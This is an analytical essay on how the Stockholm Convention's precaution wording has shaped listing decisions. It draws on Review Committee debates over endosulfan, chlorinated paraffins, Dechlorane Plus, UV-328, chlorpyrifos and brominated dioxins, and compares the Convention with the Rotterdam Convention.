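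The burden of proof mattered to the outcome. The International Court of Justice found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform Argentina and the joint river commission, and to negotiate, before authorising the mills. It found, by eleven votes to three, no breach of the duties to protect the river. There was "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had been careless or that the mill's discharges had caused harm, and the mill stayed open. If Uruguay had borne the burden of proof, gaps in the evidence would have counted against it, and it might have lost on this point too.

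The ordinary burden of proof can work in favor of precaution, because it helps whichever side is defending itself. In EC–Hormones, the trade panel placed the burden on the Europeans because they were the ones restricting a product. The WTO Appellate Body reversed this and held that the complaining countries must first make out a case, which protected the cautious regulator. In Pulp Mills, the defending state was the one that had allowed the risky activity.

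The judges said that precaution does not automatically change the burden of proof. Governments can still change it by treaty, as they did in the protocol on dumping at sea.

They also held that Article 1 of the river treaty, which sets out the treaty's objective, "informs the interpretation" of the other duties but does not "by itself lay down specific rights and obligations". Article 1 of the Stockholm Convention is the same kind of provision. If a numbered article on objectives creates no specific duty, a statement in the preamble can hardly create one.

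### Recitals in European Union law

European Union laws also begin with a list of reasons, called recitals, which the Union's courts use to interpret the articles that follow. But in *Nilsson* (1998), a Swedish criminal case about breeding from Belgian Blue cattle, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the preamble to a Community act has no binding legal force, and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the act's provisions.

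Recitals in EU legislation have a legal status close to that of treaty preambles, though the Court of Justice states it more flatly than international tribunals tend to. The EU's AI Act opens with 180 recitals. Whether a company may release a model depends on the Act's articles and annexes, and the recitals can only help to interpret them.

### Reading the Stockholm criteria with and without the preamble

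The invented industrial fluid resembling PCBs can show how much difference the precaution statement makes. Suppose the fluid barely dissolves but clings to fine silt, and rivers and ocean currents carry the silt to distant coasts. To pass the screening criterion on long-range transport, the fluid has to travel through air, water or migratory species. The question is then whether being carried on silt counts as transport "through water". The Review Committee later faced a similar question about UV-328, a plastic additive.

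The word "through" could be read narrowly to cover only chemicals dissolved in the water, or broadly to cover chemicals the water carries in any form.

Even without the precaution statement, the treaty's context and purpose favor reading "through water" broadly, to include chemicals carried on silt as well as dissolved ones. The ordinary meaning allows a narrower reading too, so the context matters. In the first statement of the preamble, the Parties describe POPs as moving "through air, water and migratory species". A migrating goose carries the chemical in its body fat, so "through" must mean something like "by way of", which would include silt in a current. The treaty's purpose supports the same reading, because contamination that arrives on silt can do as much damage as contamination that arrives dissolved.

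The precaution statement slightly strengthens the broad reading. Governments that describe precaution as underlying their concerns probably did not want a dangerous chemical to fail at the first stage because of how it travels. But the manufacturer's government could also quote the preamble, where the Parties recognise that environmental and trade agreements support each other and reaffirm each state's right to exploit its own resources. The precaution statement is also vague, so it has trouble meeting Mbengue's condition about precise wording.

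More fundamentally, precaution adds little here because it is a way of handling uncertain facts, and the only uncertainty in this example is about the meaning of a word. Everyone agrees that the silt travels and that the fluid travels with it.

The precaution statement is more useful when everyone accepts that silt counts but the evidence is thin. If laboratories had found the fluid in three of twenty mud samples from a remote bay, and a small harbour nearby might be the source, the dispute would be about how much proof to require. The statement would support members who wanted to let the proposal continue without first ruling out the harbour. Its contribution would still be modest, because Annex D already sets a lower standard by accepting monitoring data showing that long-range transport may have occurred. The preamble adds a reason not to raise that standard by interpretation.

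The preamble has no effect on a clear number, such as the two-day half-life in air, and it cannot stand in for missing data.

If the negotiators had deleted only the precaution statement from the preamble, the two precautionary requirements in Article 8 would still bind the Review Committee and the Conference of the Parties. If they had instead kept the statement and deleted those requirements, governments could still have quoted it in arguments over an unclear criterion. But a government that voted against a listing because the science was incomplete would have broken no rule, and its critics could have cited only a statement of shared concern against it.

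## How has the Review Committee used precaution when evidence was thin?

The Review Committee has several times moved a chemical forward on thin evidence, and members arguing for this have quoted the Convention's precautionary wording. That wording has rarely been enough by itself to advance a proposal. The Committee nearly always decides by consensus, so two or three members who want more studies can delay a proposal for a year or longer, even when most of their colleagues are satisfied with the evidence.

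The hardest disputes have come at the second stage of review, where the Committee must decide whether a chemical's spread over long distances is likely to cause significant harm. The evidence on toxicity is often the weakest. Chemists can measure fairly quickly how long a substance lasts and how strongly it builds up in fish, but finding out what a low dose does over a lifetime takes long studies, which may not exist for a newer chemical.

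### Endosulfan: three votes in three years

Endosulfan is an insecticide that farmers sprayed on cotton and many other crops. In 2007, the European Community proposed listing it, and India, a major producer and user, opposed the proposal.

When the Committee met in October 2008, its chair, Reiner Arndt of Germany, noted that it had made every decision so far by consensus and said he hoped this would continue, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *4th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2008). By the end of the week, members had voted for the first time, deciding that endosulfan met the screening criteria. They voted again in 2009 to move it past the risk profile. In a third vote, they recommended eliminating endosulfan, with exemptions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2010).

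The 2009 decision on endosulfan may be less precautionary than it looks. Members moved the chemical forward while inviting governments to send more information on how it harms human health. But the Convention requires significant harm to either health or the environment, so members who were confident about the environmental damage could leave the question of human harm unsettled without much risk.

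The dispute also raised the question of whose interests the experts served. At the 2008 meeting, IPEN complained that a conflict of interest seemed designed to derail the review of a chemical "of critical concern to communities worldwide", presumably endosulfan. Two years later, Colombia's member asked whether working for a government was itself a conflict. The Convention's legal adviser, Masa Nagai, answered that members are accountable to the Conference of the Parties, not to their own governments. In the later disputes, members still mostly took the same side as their governments' observers.

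Voting allowed endosulfan to clear one stage at each annual meeting, and the Conference listed it in 2011. But the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's histories of the Committee don't mention votes on any other chemical. One likely reason is that outvoting a country achieves little if that country can opt out of the listing afterwards. The main producers are more likely to apply a ban at home if they have agreed to it in the Committee.

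### Short-chain chlorinated paraffins: nine years on one step

Short-chain chlorinated paraffins (SCCPs) are oily industrial chemicals that manufacturers put into metal-cutting fluids, rubber and plastics. The proposal to list them reached the Committee in November 2006, and members agreed to draft a risk profile, which they adopted in 2015.

In 2008, the Committee discussed the draft risk profile for short-chain chlorinated paraffins (SCCPs) throughout the week, then deferred it to the next meeting. In 2009, it kept SCCPs at the risk profile stage. In 2010, it sent the draft back to a working group, which was to discuss how the Annex E criteria applied to SCCPs and use the results of a proposed study on how chlorinated paraffins act in combination.

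Combinations matter because people and animals carry many pollutants at once. Marco Vighi, a scientist from the University of Milano-Bicocca, had explained to the Committee in 2008 that there are two standard ways to estimate the toxicity of a mixture:

- Concentration addition is for chemicals that harm the body in the same way. It treats them as doses of a single substance. If three such chemicals are each present at 40% of their harmful dose, the total is 120%, and the mixture counts as harmful.
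- Independent action is for chemicals that work in different ways. It combines their separate effects, so three chemicals that are each too dilute to do anything count as harmless together.

Often nobody knows which model fits a mixture's toxicity. Vighi suggested using concentration addition by default because it gives a reasonable worst-case estimate, although it generally overestimates toxicity. An observer from the United States objected that applying it to every mixture was unscientific and would almost always overestimate harm.

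This argument about method was really about precaution, because a default decides which error the Committee will make when data are missing. Assuming concentration addition produces more false alarms, while assuming independent action misses more harms. Experts have to choose one before they can say whether harm is "likely", and Article 8 contains no guidance on which.

The SCCP review also exposed a gap in the Convention's precautionary procedure. The Committee cannot stop a proposal for lack of full scientific certainty, but Article 8 sets no deadline for finishing a risk profile. The proposing Party can appeal only a rejection, so it has to wait if the Committee postpones its decision.

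Production continued in the meantime. Alaska Community Action on Toxics, a campaign group, told the Committee in 2022 that manufacturers had made 1.1 million tons of chlorinated paraffins of all chain lengths in 2015. That is nearly as much as the world's output of PCBs over six decades. The group also suggested that manufacturers had switched to medium-chain versions after the Conference listed the short-chain ones.

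### Dechlorane Plus: an argument about who may be cautious

Dechlorane Plus is a flame retardant used in electrical cables, televisions, cars and aircraft. Companies were marketing it as a replacement for decaBDE, a flame retardant that the Conference had already listed. Norway proposed listing Dechlorane Plus in 2019, and the Committee considered its risk profile in January 2021.

Almost everyone accepted that Dechlorane Plus persists, builds up in living things and travels far. The toxicity data were much thinner. Researchers had found oxidative damage (harm to cells from reactive forms of oxygen) in species from algae to rats, and signs of nerve damage in zebrafish and earthworms. They had also found that mothers pass the chemical to their embryos in several species, including humans. But long-term toxicity studies were lacking, and some positive results came from high doses. One member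 objected that high-dose experiments designed to reveal how a chemical acts on the body cannot show that it does harm in the environment.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *16th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2021) describes the debate that followed. Belgium's member cited the precautionary principle and said the Committee should not wait to see the effects if there was evidence that they might occur. An observer from Switzerland quoted the Convention's sentence on scientific certainty and doubted that long-term studies would be available in a reasonable time. Japan's member replied that the data were not sufficient or reliable enough to show significant harm. A British observer also thought the evidence was insufficient, but added that this did not mean the chemical was safe.

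China's member argued that the Committee is a scientific body and that only the Parties may decide to apply precaution. If that were right, the sentence on certainty would have no effect when experts weigh the evidence. The Convention's legal officer, Yvonne Ewang Sanvincenti, confirmed that the paragraph containing that sentence relates to the Committee's work. This is plainly the better reading, since the sentence appears in the instructions for what the Committee does with a risk profile.

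Her answer did not change the result. The doubters could accept the sentence on certainty and still deny that significant harm was likely. China's member also noticed that the word "significant" was missing from the draft conclusion, and the Committee put it back.

The interim chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, said he had no intention of calling a vote, and the Committee deferred the decision for a year. Norway's member pointed out that most members wanted to proceed and that the Committee had agreed on other chemicals with equally limited data. Ghana and Suriname doubted that a year would bring enough new evidence to change anything.

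New evidence partly addressed the complaint about high doses. In January 2022, a researcher from the University of California, Irvine presented experiments in which rats on a high-fat diet received low doses of Dechlorane Plus. The rats developed problems in the pancreas and fat tissue and a predisposition to type 2 diabetes.

On the last day, the members nevertheless considered a draft decision to postpone again, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *17th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2022). Norway's member, Christina Tolfsen, proposed an alternative that would adopt the profile, acknowledge that the toxicity data were limited and cite precaution. She complained that her colleagues were demanding more data on harm than they had demanded for the other criteria. The members from Japan and Denmark preferred to wait for a long-term British study of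 fish, whose first results were due that June.

Dawson explained that another postponement would push the Conference's decision from 2023 to 2025. He proposed adopting the profile with a reference to precaution and revising it once the new data came in. Japan's member asked what would happen if the new data showed no harm. This was only partly resolved. Under the decision, the working group was to look for further information and, if appropriate, bring a revised profile to the next meeting. The members from Austria and Denmark asked for the meeting report to record their reservations, and the Committee adopted the profile.

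Precaution clearly helped here by giving the majority wording that admitted the data were weak, which the doubters could accept more easily than a claim that the evidence was complete. But other things had changed since 2021. There were new studies, and a second delay would have lasted two years. China's member also told the Committee that his country was considering its own ban on Dechlorane Plus and would probably adopt it that year, and an observer from China spoke in favour of moving the chemical forward. Precaution alone would probably not have been enough, since it had failed with much the same membership a year earlier.

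### UV-328: does drifting plastic count?

UV-328 protects plastics and other products from sunlight. Switzerland proposed listing it, and the Committee screened it at its January 2021 meeting. Members agreed fairly easily that it persists, builds up in living things and can do harm, but they disagreed about how it travels.

UV-328 is not expected to travel far as a gas, but Andreas Buser, who presented the Swiss case, argued that it sticks to fine particles in the air and moves with them. He proposed a second route, in which plastic waste carries the chemical across the sea, seabirds swallow the plastic, and UV-328 passes into their bodies. There were few measurements of UV-328 in air, and Buser called the plastic route a hypothesis.

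This raised a legal question and a factual one. The legal question was whether a chemical inside a piece of floating plastic is moving "through water", which resembles the earlier question about the industrial fluid carried on silt. China's member noted that the Convention does not mention plastic. Buser replied that Annex D does not define transport through water, and that something in the water can be natural or man-made. A government observer warned against changing the criteria through "modernization of precedent" rather than by amending the treaty.

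Industry observers' worry that every plastic additive would now qualify as a POP is exaggerated. As one member answered, an additive would still have to meet the other three criteria. Most would presumably fail at least one.

A representative of the European Chemical Industry Council said the claim that plastic carries UV-328 over long distances was speculative. He added that long-range transport is difficult to tell from local pollution because companies had sold UV-328 for many uses over decades. Shige Takada, of Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology, cited studies of Tokyo Bay in which plastic fragments one to five millimetres across reached the open ocean instead of settling in coastal mud.

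The Committee passed UV-328 to the next stage without objection. Members could be lenient because screening does not commit anyone to a ban, and several expected more evidence to appear once a review was under way. They also set up a group to write guidance on long-range transport.

By January 2022, the evidence was better. Researchers had found UV-328 in Arctic wildlife, including seabird eggs, and in birds on remote southern islands. One study compared the birds with their prey. The prey did not contain UV-328 at levels that would explain the concentrations in the birds, and the birds with high concentrations had plastic in their stomachs, so the plastic was the likely source.

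Fourteen members spoke in favour of the risk profile on the last day. China's member, Jianxin Hu, wanted to wait, because the studies that showed harm had used high concentrations. He then offered to accept the profile if it referred to the precautionary approach of the Rio Declaration. The members from Austria, Norway and Belgium agreed, but stressed that they saw no uncertainty that called for precaution. Supporters had already dropped marine plastic from the profile's concluding statement as a concession.

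The doubter asked for the reference to precaution, and the supporters would have preferred to leave it out. A year earlier, China had argued that precaution was not the Committee's business. The reversal makes sense, because a decision that cites precaution records that the evidence was incomplete. That suits someone who is about to concede but does not want the case to become a precedent. Supporters who think they have proved their case have reason to dislike it.

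If Hu hoped to avoid a precedent, he only partly succeeded. The Committee later adopted guidance that includes plastic as a means of transport, and members cited it in the 2025 debate on brominated dioxins. IISD, the research institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, reported that in September 2022 the Committee recommended listing both UV-328 and Dechlorane Plus.

### Chlorpyrifos: flexible criteria did the work

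Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that was still in use in several members' countries when the European Union's proposal came up in January 2022. It is highly toxic to birds and even more so to bees, and studies link exposure to impaired brain development in children. The difficulty was with the numbers in Annex D:

| Property | Threshold | Evidence for chlorpyrifos |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in sediment | Over six months | 144 days, in one study of sediment without oxygen |
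| Bioconcentration factor | Over 5,000 | 440 to 5,100 in fish |
| Log Kow | Over 5 | 4.7 to 5.2 |

Computer models did not predict that it would travel far. Yet monitoring had found it in Arctic air, snow, sea ice and wildlife.

The European Union's case relied on the alternatives that Annex D allows. Valentina Bertato, who presented it, argued that even moderate build-up is a serious concern in a chemical this toxic. India's member, Ved Prakash Mishra, objected that nobody had explained how a substance that breaks down quickly in air could reach the Arctic. Others thought the explanation could wait, because the chemical was evidently there. Dawson pointed out that the word "or" separates the tests for long-range transport, so a chemical need not pass all of them. This reading is correct, so supporters did not need to rely on the sentence on scientific certainty.

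Fifteen members supported moving on. When Dawson asked whether the Committee could adopt the decision, Mishra objected again. Dawson said that the meeting report could include members' comments, then repeated his question, and the Committee adopted it. Consensus in the Committee evidently requires only that nobody insist on blocking a decision, even if some members disagree. A chair can sometimes reach it by offering to record an objection.

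Doubts had more effect at the next stage. In September 2022, the Committee deferred the risk profile because some members questioned how severe the harm was. It adopted the profile in October 2023 and recommended listing in September 2024.

### Brominated dioxins: who has to prove what?

The Convention has covered chlorinated dioxins and furans since the beginning. Their brominated relatives, some of which contain both bromine and chlorine, are unintended by-products of open waste burning, plastics recycling and the manufacture of brominated flame retardants. These passed the Committee's screening in 2024, and a draft risk profile was ready for its meeting of 29 September to 3 October 2025.

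About 4,200 variants of these chemicals are theoretically possible, far more than anyone has tested. The drafters filled the gaps by "read-across", using data on similar substances. An observer from Austria defended this by saying that the brominated chemicals bind to the same receptor in the body as the chlorinated ones. China's member, Xuezhi Xiao, replied that read-across could introduce its own uncertainties and called the information fragmented. Monitoring data were also scarce, partly because laboratories lack reference standards for these chemicals.

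IPEN, Buser (by now Switzerland's member) and Dawson reminded the meeting that a lack of full scientific certainty should not stop the proposal. Xiao, Amit Raj of India and Hassan Azhar of the Maldives still objected on the last day. Raj quoted studies saying that little is known about these substances, but Dawson ruled the studies out of the discussion because the other members had not reviewed them.

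Zambia's member, Nosiku Munyinda, asked the objectors for evidence that the criteria were not met. Xiao answered that the "burden of proof" lay with those who wanted the chemicals to go forward, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. Article 8 does place the burden on them.

The amount of proof Xiao wanted is harder to defend. He did not deny that the chemicals travel or that they harm people, but he thought the evidence too weak, citing gaps in human cancer research and the possibility that the pollution came from nearby. The Convention requires only that significant harm be likely, and environmental harm is enough. Insisting on human cancer studies for by-products that few laboratories can measure could delay a decision indefinitely. Xiao also argued that existing controls on chlorinated dioxins would catch the brominated ones, and that separate monitoring would cost a lot for little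 benefit. He may well be right, but these points belong to the third stage of review, when the Committee compares possible controls.

Dawson then proposed adopting the profile now, gathering more information and revising it later if necessary, which had worked for Dechlorane Plus. Fifteen members backed him. Raj asked how the Committee could adopt something without consensus, and what would happen if no more information came. Xiao said he was against voting and objected even to choosing between options, because it might look like a vote. Raj cited the deferral of chlorpyrifos as a precedent, and the Committee postponed the decision to 2026.

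The endosulfan decisions show that the Committee can vote at this stage. If the fifteen supporters had voted for the profile, the three sceptics had voted against it, and everyone else had abstained, it would have passed by 15 to 3. The sceptics' power therefore came largely from a custom the majority chose to respect.

A small minority was able to stop the decision, though accounts differ on how much members disagreed. The BRS Secretariat's *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025), a press release from the office that serves the Stockholm Convention and two related treaties, says members agreed that the chemicals meet all the criteria for POPs and disagreed only about whether global controls were warranted. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, members could not agree in the working session on long-range transport or on harm to human health. Buser told the meeting that only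 one member had doubts, and only about human health.

The Committee met again in Rome from 21 to 25 September 2026. Its agenda included a revised profile of the brominated dioxins, with particular attention to the link between their long-range transport and harm to people. The Stockholm Convention's web page for the *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* lists an online briefing on the outcomes but not the outcomes themselves.

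Two flame retardants common in plastics were also up for screening. Norway had proposed decabromodiphenylethane (DBDPE), and the European Union had proposed bis(2-ethylhexyl) tetrabromophthalate (TBPH). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's preview of the session, *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, explains that the Committee would decide only whether to draft a risk profile for each. Even if both passed, the Committee would still have to argue over how much evidence of harm is enough.

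### How much time did the delays cost?

The table below shows the time from when a proposal first came before the Committee to when the Conference listed the chemical. It excludes the time a government took to notice the problem and prepare a proposal.

| Chemical | First before the Committee | Risk profile adopted | Listing recommended | Listed | Years (to nearest half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
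| SCCPs | 2006 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 10½ |
| Endosulfan | 2007 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 3½ |
| Methoxychlor | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 3½ |
| Dechlorane Plus | 2019 | 2022 | 2022 | 2023 | 3½ |
| UV-328 | 2021 | 2022 | 2022 | 2023 | 2½ |
| Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins | 2022 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 3½ |
| Chlorpyrifos | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 3½ |
| Brominated dioxins | 2024 | Deferred in 2025 | – | – | – |

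A year's postponement in the Committee often doesn't delay a chemical's listing. The Committee meets about once a year but the Conference normally meets every two years, so a chemical delayed by a year may still reach the same Conference. Methoxychlor, an old pesticide, passed screening at the same meeting as Dechlorane Plus and cleared its risk profile a year earlier, yet the Conference listed both in 2023. Chlorpyrifos was also delayed by a year and still reached the 2025 Conference together with the medium-chain paraffins. Dawson told members in 2021 that deferring Dechlorane Plus would still allow a listing in 2023, which made the deferral easier to accept.

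The brominated dioxins were the only chemicals under review in 2025, so the postponement left the next Conference with no new chemical to consider. IISD notes that this has not happened since 2009. If the Conference keeps meeting every two years, the earliest they could be listed has moved from 2027 to 2029.

The case of methoxychlor also suggests that thin evidence is not the only thing that slows a review. Several countries had banned it more than 15 years earlier, nobody reported current production, and no Party asked for an exemption. The Committee adopted its risk profile without objection at the same meeting where it deadlocked over Dechlorane Plus. The data on methoxychlor may have been better, but members also had little to lose by listing it, whereas industry was still adopting Dechlorane Plus as a substitute for banned chemicals. In 2022, India's member asked to hear about the economic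 consequences of acting on Dechlorane Plus before deciding whether it was harmful enough to warrant action. The Convention keeps those two questions separate, but members who expect a ban to be expensive have a reason to ask for more studies.

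## Does the precaution wording explain what governments finally decide?

The precaution wording probably explains only a small part of what governments finally decide. The Conference of the Parties has listed every chemical the Review Committee recommended. This is consistent with precaution, but the instruction to decide "in a precautionary manner" explains less of the record than governments' ability to vote down an objector, soften a ban with exemptions, or opt out of it afterwards.

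The record is also less impressive than it sounds, because a high approval rate is expected when a proposal reaches the Conference only after most of the Committee's 31 government-nominated experts have accepted it. Doubtful cases tend to stall in the Committee, as short-chain chlorinated paraffins did for ten years. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin put the record's total at 22 in October 2025, although its chronology names about 25 chemicals or groups.

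The Conference has also followed only part of a recommendation. The Committee had recommended listing hexachlorobutadiene, an industrial chemical that also forms as a by-product, in both Annex A and Annex C. At the 2015 Conference, one Party brought new information and argued that the cost and technology of controlling accidental releases were uncertain. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the Conference then listed the chemical in Annex A alone and sent the Annex C question back to the Committee. It added the chemical to Annex C two years later. The uncertainty was about the remedy rather than the harm, and Principle 15's definition of precaution hardly addresses uncertainty of that kind.

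### The 2015 vote

In May 2015, the Conference could not reach consensus on pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, so it held a vote that required a three-fourths majority. PAN International's *Decisions taken at the 2015 Conference of the Parties*, a summary by a network that campaigns against pesticides, describes this as the Convention's first such vote.

India opposed the listing and disputed that pentachlorophenol travels far enough to qualify, although others pointed to measurements from the Arctic. On the last evening, India proposed Annex B instead, with permission to use the chemical in fibreboard and particleboard for at least ten years. The European Union, Switzerland, Japan and the African countries refused. The president of the meeting then asked whether governments could postpone the decision until 2017. Switzerland responded by asking whether they had exhausted all efforts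 at consensus, which is the condition for a vote.

Ninety Parties voted to list the chemical, two voted against and eight abstained. The proposal needed 69 of the 92 votes cast for or against. The European Union's vote counted for 26 countries, but the proposal would have passed easily without it.

Several governments disliked deciding by vote. China called consensus a "fundamental principle" and warned against making a habit of voting. Antigua and Barbuda replied, in effect, that a dissenting country should give the others adequate reasons.

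A government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle, even if nobody calls one. India had lost three votes on endosulfan in the Committee before the Conference took up the insecticide in April 2011. Just before the meeting, its agriculture minister still argued that the proposed action had no scientific basis. Misra (2011), in *Endosulfan*, reported for an Indian environmental magazine that India had agreed to the listing without opposition by the last day. The threat of another defeat may have helped persuade it, but so may the exemptions on offer and the campaign in Kerala, where officials had identified more than 4,000 victims in one district.

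Something similar happened in April 2025 with long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids (LC-PFCAs), a group of "forever chemicals" that repel water and grease. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that Russia opposed the listing and asked for more research. The Conference still listed them within days.

Decisions without this fallback have taken much longer. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's official report of the 2015 meeting, governments had still not agreed on a general rule for voting on matters of substance, so they kept deciding these by consensus except where the treaty provides for a vote. Under Article 17, governments also had to set up, "as soon as practicable", procedures for dealing with Parties that break the rules. They first met in 2005 but did not set up these procedures until 2023.

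This comparison usefully holds the membership and the preamble constant, but it is imperfect. A compliance procedure threatens governments more directly than a chemical ban does, and the precautionary requirement in Article 8 doesn't apply to the procedure.

### What made agreement cheap

Exemptions have been the most visible way of getting governments to agree. At the 2015 meeting, Russia would not accept a ban on polychlorinated naphthalenes because its industry still used them to make other chemicals. Russia later presented a revised text that exempted this use, and the Conference adopted it.

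The 2025 Conference took this much further. It listed three substances in Annex A: the LC-PFCAs, the insecticide chlorpyrifos, and medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs), which manufacturers add to PVC and many other products. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025) describes more than 30 hours of small-group negotiation, much of it about exemptions.

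The exemptions for chlorpyrifos cover various crop and pest combinations, as well as locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks, and termites in building foundations. Those for MCCPs include metalworking fluids, certain building materials and paint for ammunition, and some can last until 2041. The Committee had considered alternatives for all the uses it could identify, and did not think many of these exemptions were necessary. The European Union asked governments to stop bringing new exemption requests to the Conference, though one observer recalled that the EU had itself requested exemptions for defence uses.

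When the Committee met that October, Timo Seppälä, its member from Finland, explained that some countries had checked how they used the chemicals only after the Committee finished its work, and that industries such as defence had not supplied information in time. An observer from South Africa said it looked as though the Conference had undone the Committee's work. She wanted countries to show that they had assessed several alternatives before they could get an exemption.

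Her proposal is roughly what one would expect if governments applied precaution to exemptions as well as to listings, but they evidently do not. It is doubtful whether this breaches Article 8, because the article's precautionary requirement may not cover exemptions.

Exemptions sometimes end. A country has to register for most of them, and under Article 4 a registration normally expires five years after the listing takes effect, unless the Conference extends it. Once no country is registered for a use, no country can register for it again. A UK government treaty paper (2024) records that the Conference closed several exemptions for PFOS, a stain repellent, in this way, including those for carpets, textiles and paper. But the 2025 Conference gave South Korea four more years to use PFOS and a related chemical in fire-fighting foam.

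Governments could easily accept some bans without exemptions because the chemical was already going out of use. Manufacturers had mostly abandoned the original twelve before the treaty existed. In 2015, several governments said they had already banned the three chemicals under discussion, and Misra counted 81 countries that had banned endosulfan or were doing so before the Conference listed it. This explanation doesn't apply to MCCPs, which remain in wide use and have a long list of exemptions. That list suggests that governments readily accept a ban when they no longer need the chemical, and otherwise negotiate until the ban exempts many of the uses they still need.

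The evidence that funding secures agreement is weaker. Article 13 of the treaty, in the Centre for International Law's copy, requires developed countries to cover the "agreed full incremental costs", meaning the extra cost to poorer Parties of meeting their duties. The Global Environment Facility, the fund that handles most of this money, allocated $413 million to the Convention in its latest four-year budget. In 2015 the Conference complained that the fund had not increased its support, but it still listed all three chemicals. One government said it would not oppose listing the naphthalenes but warned that countries needing help could not accept further listings unless funding grew, a warning that has not come true so far.

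### One chemical, two treaties

The Rotterdam Convention, a separate treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, offers a comparison. Most of its 167 Parties have also joined the Stockholm Convention. Listing a chemical under the Rotterdam Convention requires exporting countries to share information about it and leaves importing countries to decide whether to accept it, but does not ban it.

Governments find it harder to agree to this than to a ban, though one would expect it to be easier. In 2006, they agreed that chrysotile asbestos met all the criteria for listing, but in 2025 six countries were still blocking the listing. At that year's meeting, governments listed two pesticides and postponed decisions on eight other substances.

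Chlorpyrifos was one of the eight. The two treaties' Conferences met in Geneva during the same two weeks. Governments agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos under the Stockholm Convention, but days later they failed to agree to share information about it under the Rotterdam Convention. Russia opposed the Rotterdam listing and denied that the chemical met the criteria.

The treaties differ in several ways that could explain this:

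| | Stockholm Convention | Rotterdam Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of listing | Elimination, restriction or reduced releases | Information and consent before import |
| Decision on listing | Consensus, or a three-fourths vote as a last resort | Consensus |
| Exemptions to bargain over | Yes | No |
| Staying outside a listing | Possible | Not possible |
| Dedicated funding | Yes | No |
| Precaution in the listing rule | Yes | No |

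The chlorpyrifos case shows that governments don't simply respond to how dangerous a chemical is, since they considered the same chemical and much the same evidence under both the Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions. It also suggests that the voting rule matters a great deal, because a single government can block a listing under Rotterdam but not under Stockholm.

The comparison with the Rotterdam Convention cannot show how much the precaution wording contributes, because the treaties differ in other ways too. A Rotterdam listing takes effect for all Parties on a fixed date, as in the 2023 decision on the pesticide terbufos that the UK government (2024) reproduced, so a country that objects can avoid the listing only by blocking it. Some governments also thought a Rotterdam listing unnecessary for a chemical that another treaty already controlled. Some exporters of farm produce worry that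 private certification schemes treat a Rotterdam listing as a ban, though observers at the meeting doubted this.

Chrysotile is better evidence about precaution in particular. Governments accepted long ago that it meets the criteria for listing, so the countries blocking the listing can't be relying mainly on scientific uncertainty. A precaution clause like Article 8 of the Stockholm Convention would not have overcome their objection, but a three-fourths vote probably would have.

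Supporters of the Rotterdam Convention seem to have drawn the same conclusion. In 2023, they proposed a new annex for chemicals whose listing had been blocked for lack of consensus. The import procedure would have applied to these chemicals only among countries that ratified the annex. The proposal narrowly missed the three-fourths majority it needed.

### Staying outside a listing

Parties to the Stockholm Convention can vote to list a chemical, but the vote cannot force a particular government to ban it. Some Parties opt out of a listing, and they can withdraw the opt-out at any time. Others declared when they joined that a listing binds them only if they opt in.

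India made that declaration when it joined in 2006, so the vote on pentachlorophenol did not oblige India to stop using it. In October 2020, the Indian government announced that it would ratify seven listings, all for chemicals it had already banned. Neither endosulfan nor pentachlorophenol was among them.

The trade rules probably explain part of why India fought so hard against listings that would not bind it. Article 3 treats a country that has not accepted a listing as a non-Party for that chemical. While exemptions are in effect, other Parties may export the chemical to that country only if it certifies each year that it will minimise releases. Once all exemptions have lapsed, they may export it only for disposal. A country that makes the chemical at home can manage without imports, but its manufacturers will lose most of their foreign customers.

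Opt-outs also led the Conference to reopen a listing for the first time. While the Committee was reviewing the plastic additive UV-328, the airline industry assured it that aircraft makers were already switching to alternatives. After the Conference banned UV-328 in 2023, it turned out that sealing tape and adhesives on nearly 4,000 aircraft on order still contained the additive. Several countries waiting for these aircraft opted out of the whole listing.

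Ethiopia proposed an exemption for the banned chemical UV-328 in 2025. Each aircraft contains eight or nine grams of it, or about 35 kilograms for the entire order. Governments worried less about this amount than about the precedent, because a company that can get an exemption after a ban has less reason to give the Committee accurate information beforehand. In Down To Earth's *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical*, the environmental lawyer Giulia Carlini said that the proposal put the Convention's credibility in question.

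The Conference granted the exemption until the end of 2030, required annual reports from countries that use it, and strongly urged governments not to seek exemptions this way again. This was a reasonable bargain if the countries that opted out now accept the rest of the ban, but if they don't, the Conference weakened its rule and gained very little.

### What is left for precaution

If precaution strongly influenced the Conference, governments would presumably mention it when they argue for a listing. UNEP's account of the 2015 debate doesn't record any government doing so. Supporters of the pentachlorophenol ban instead defended the Committee's work as sound science. InforMEA's copy of the 2011 endosulfan decision likewise opens by citing the risk profile, the evaluation of controls and the Committee's recommendation.

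This silence is only moderate evidence that the precaution wording has no effect. By the time a chemical reaches the Conference, its supporters want to present the science as settled, and talking about precaution would draw attention to the gaps. Governments can also apply precaution without mentioning it. For example, when India and Russia asked for more research, the Conference went ahead, which is what the wording of Article 8 calls for.

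But the Conference would probably have gone ahead without that wording. If the negotiators had left out "in a precautionary manner" but kept the three-fourths rule, ninety governments would still have wanted to ban pentachlorophenol in 2015 and had the votes to do it. If the negotiators had kept the phrase but required consensus, India could have stopped the listing, much as a few countries have blocked the listing of chrysotile.

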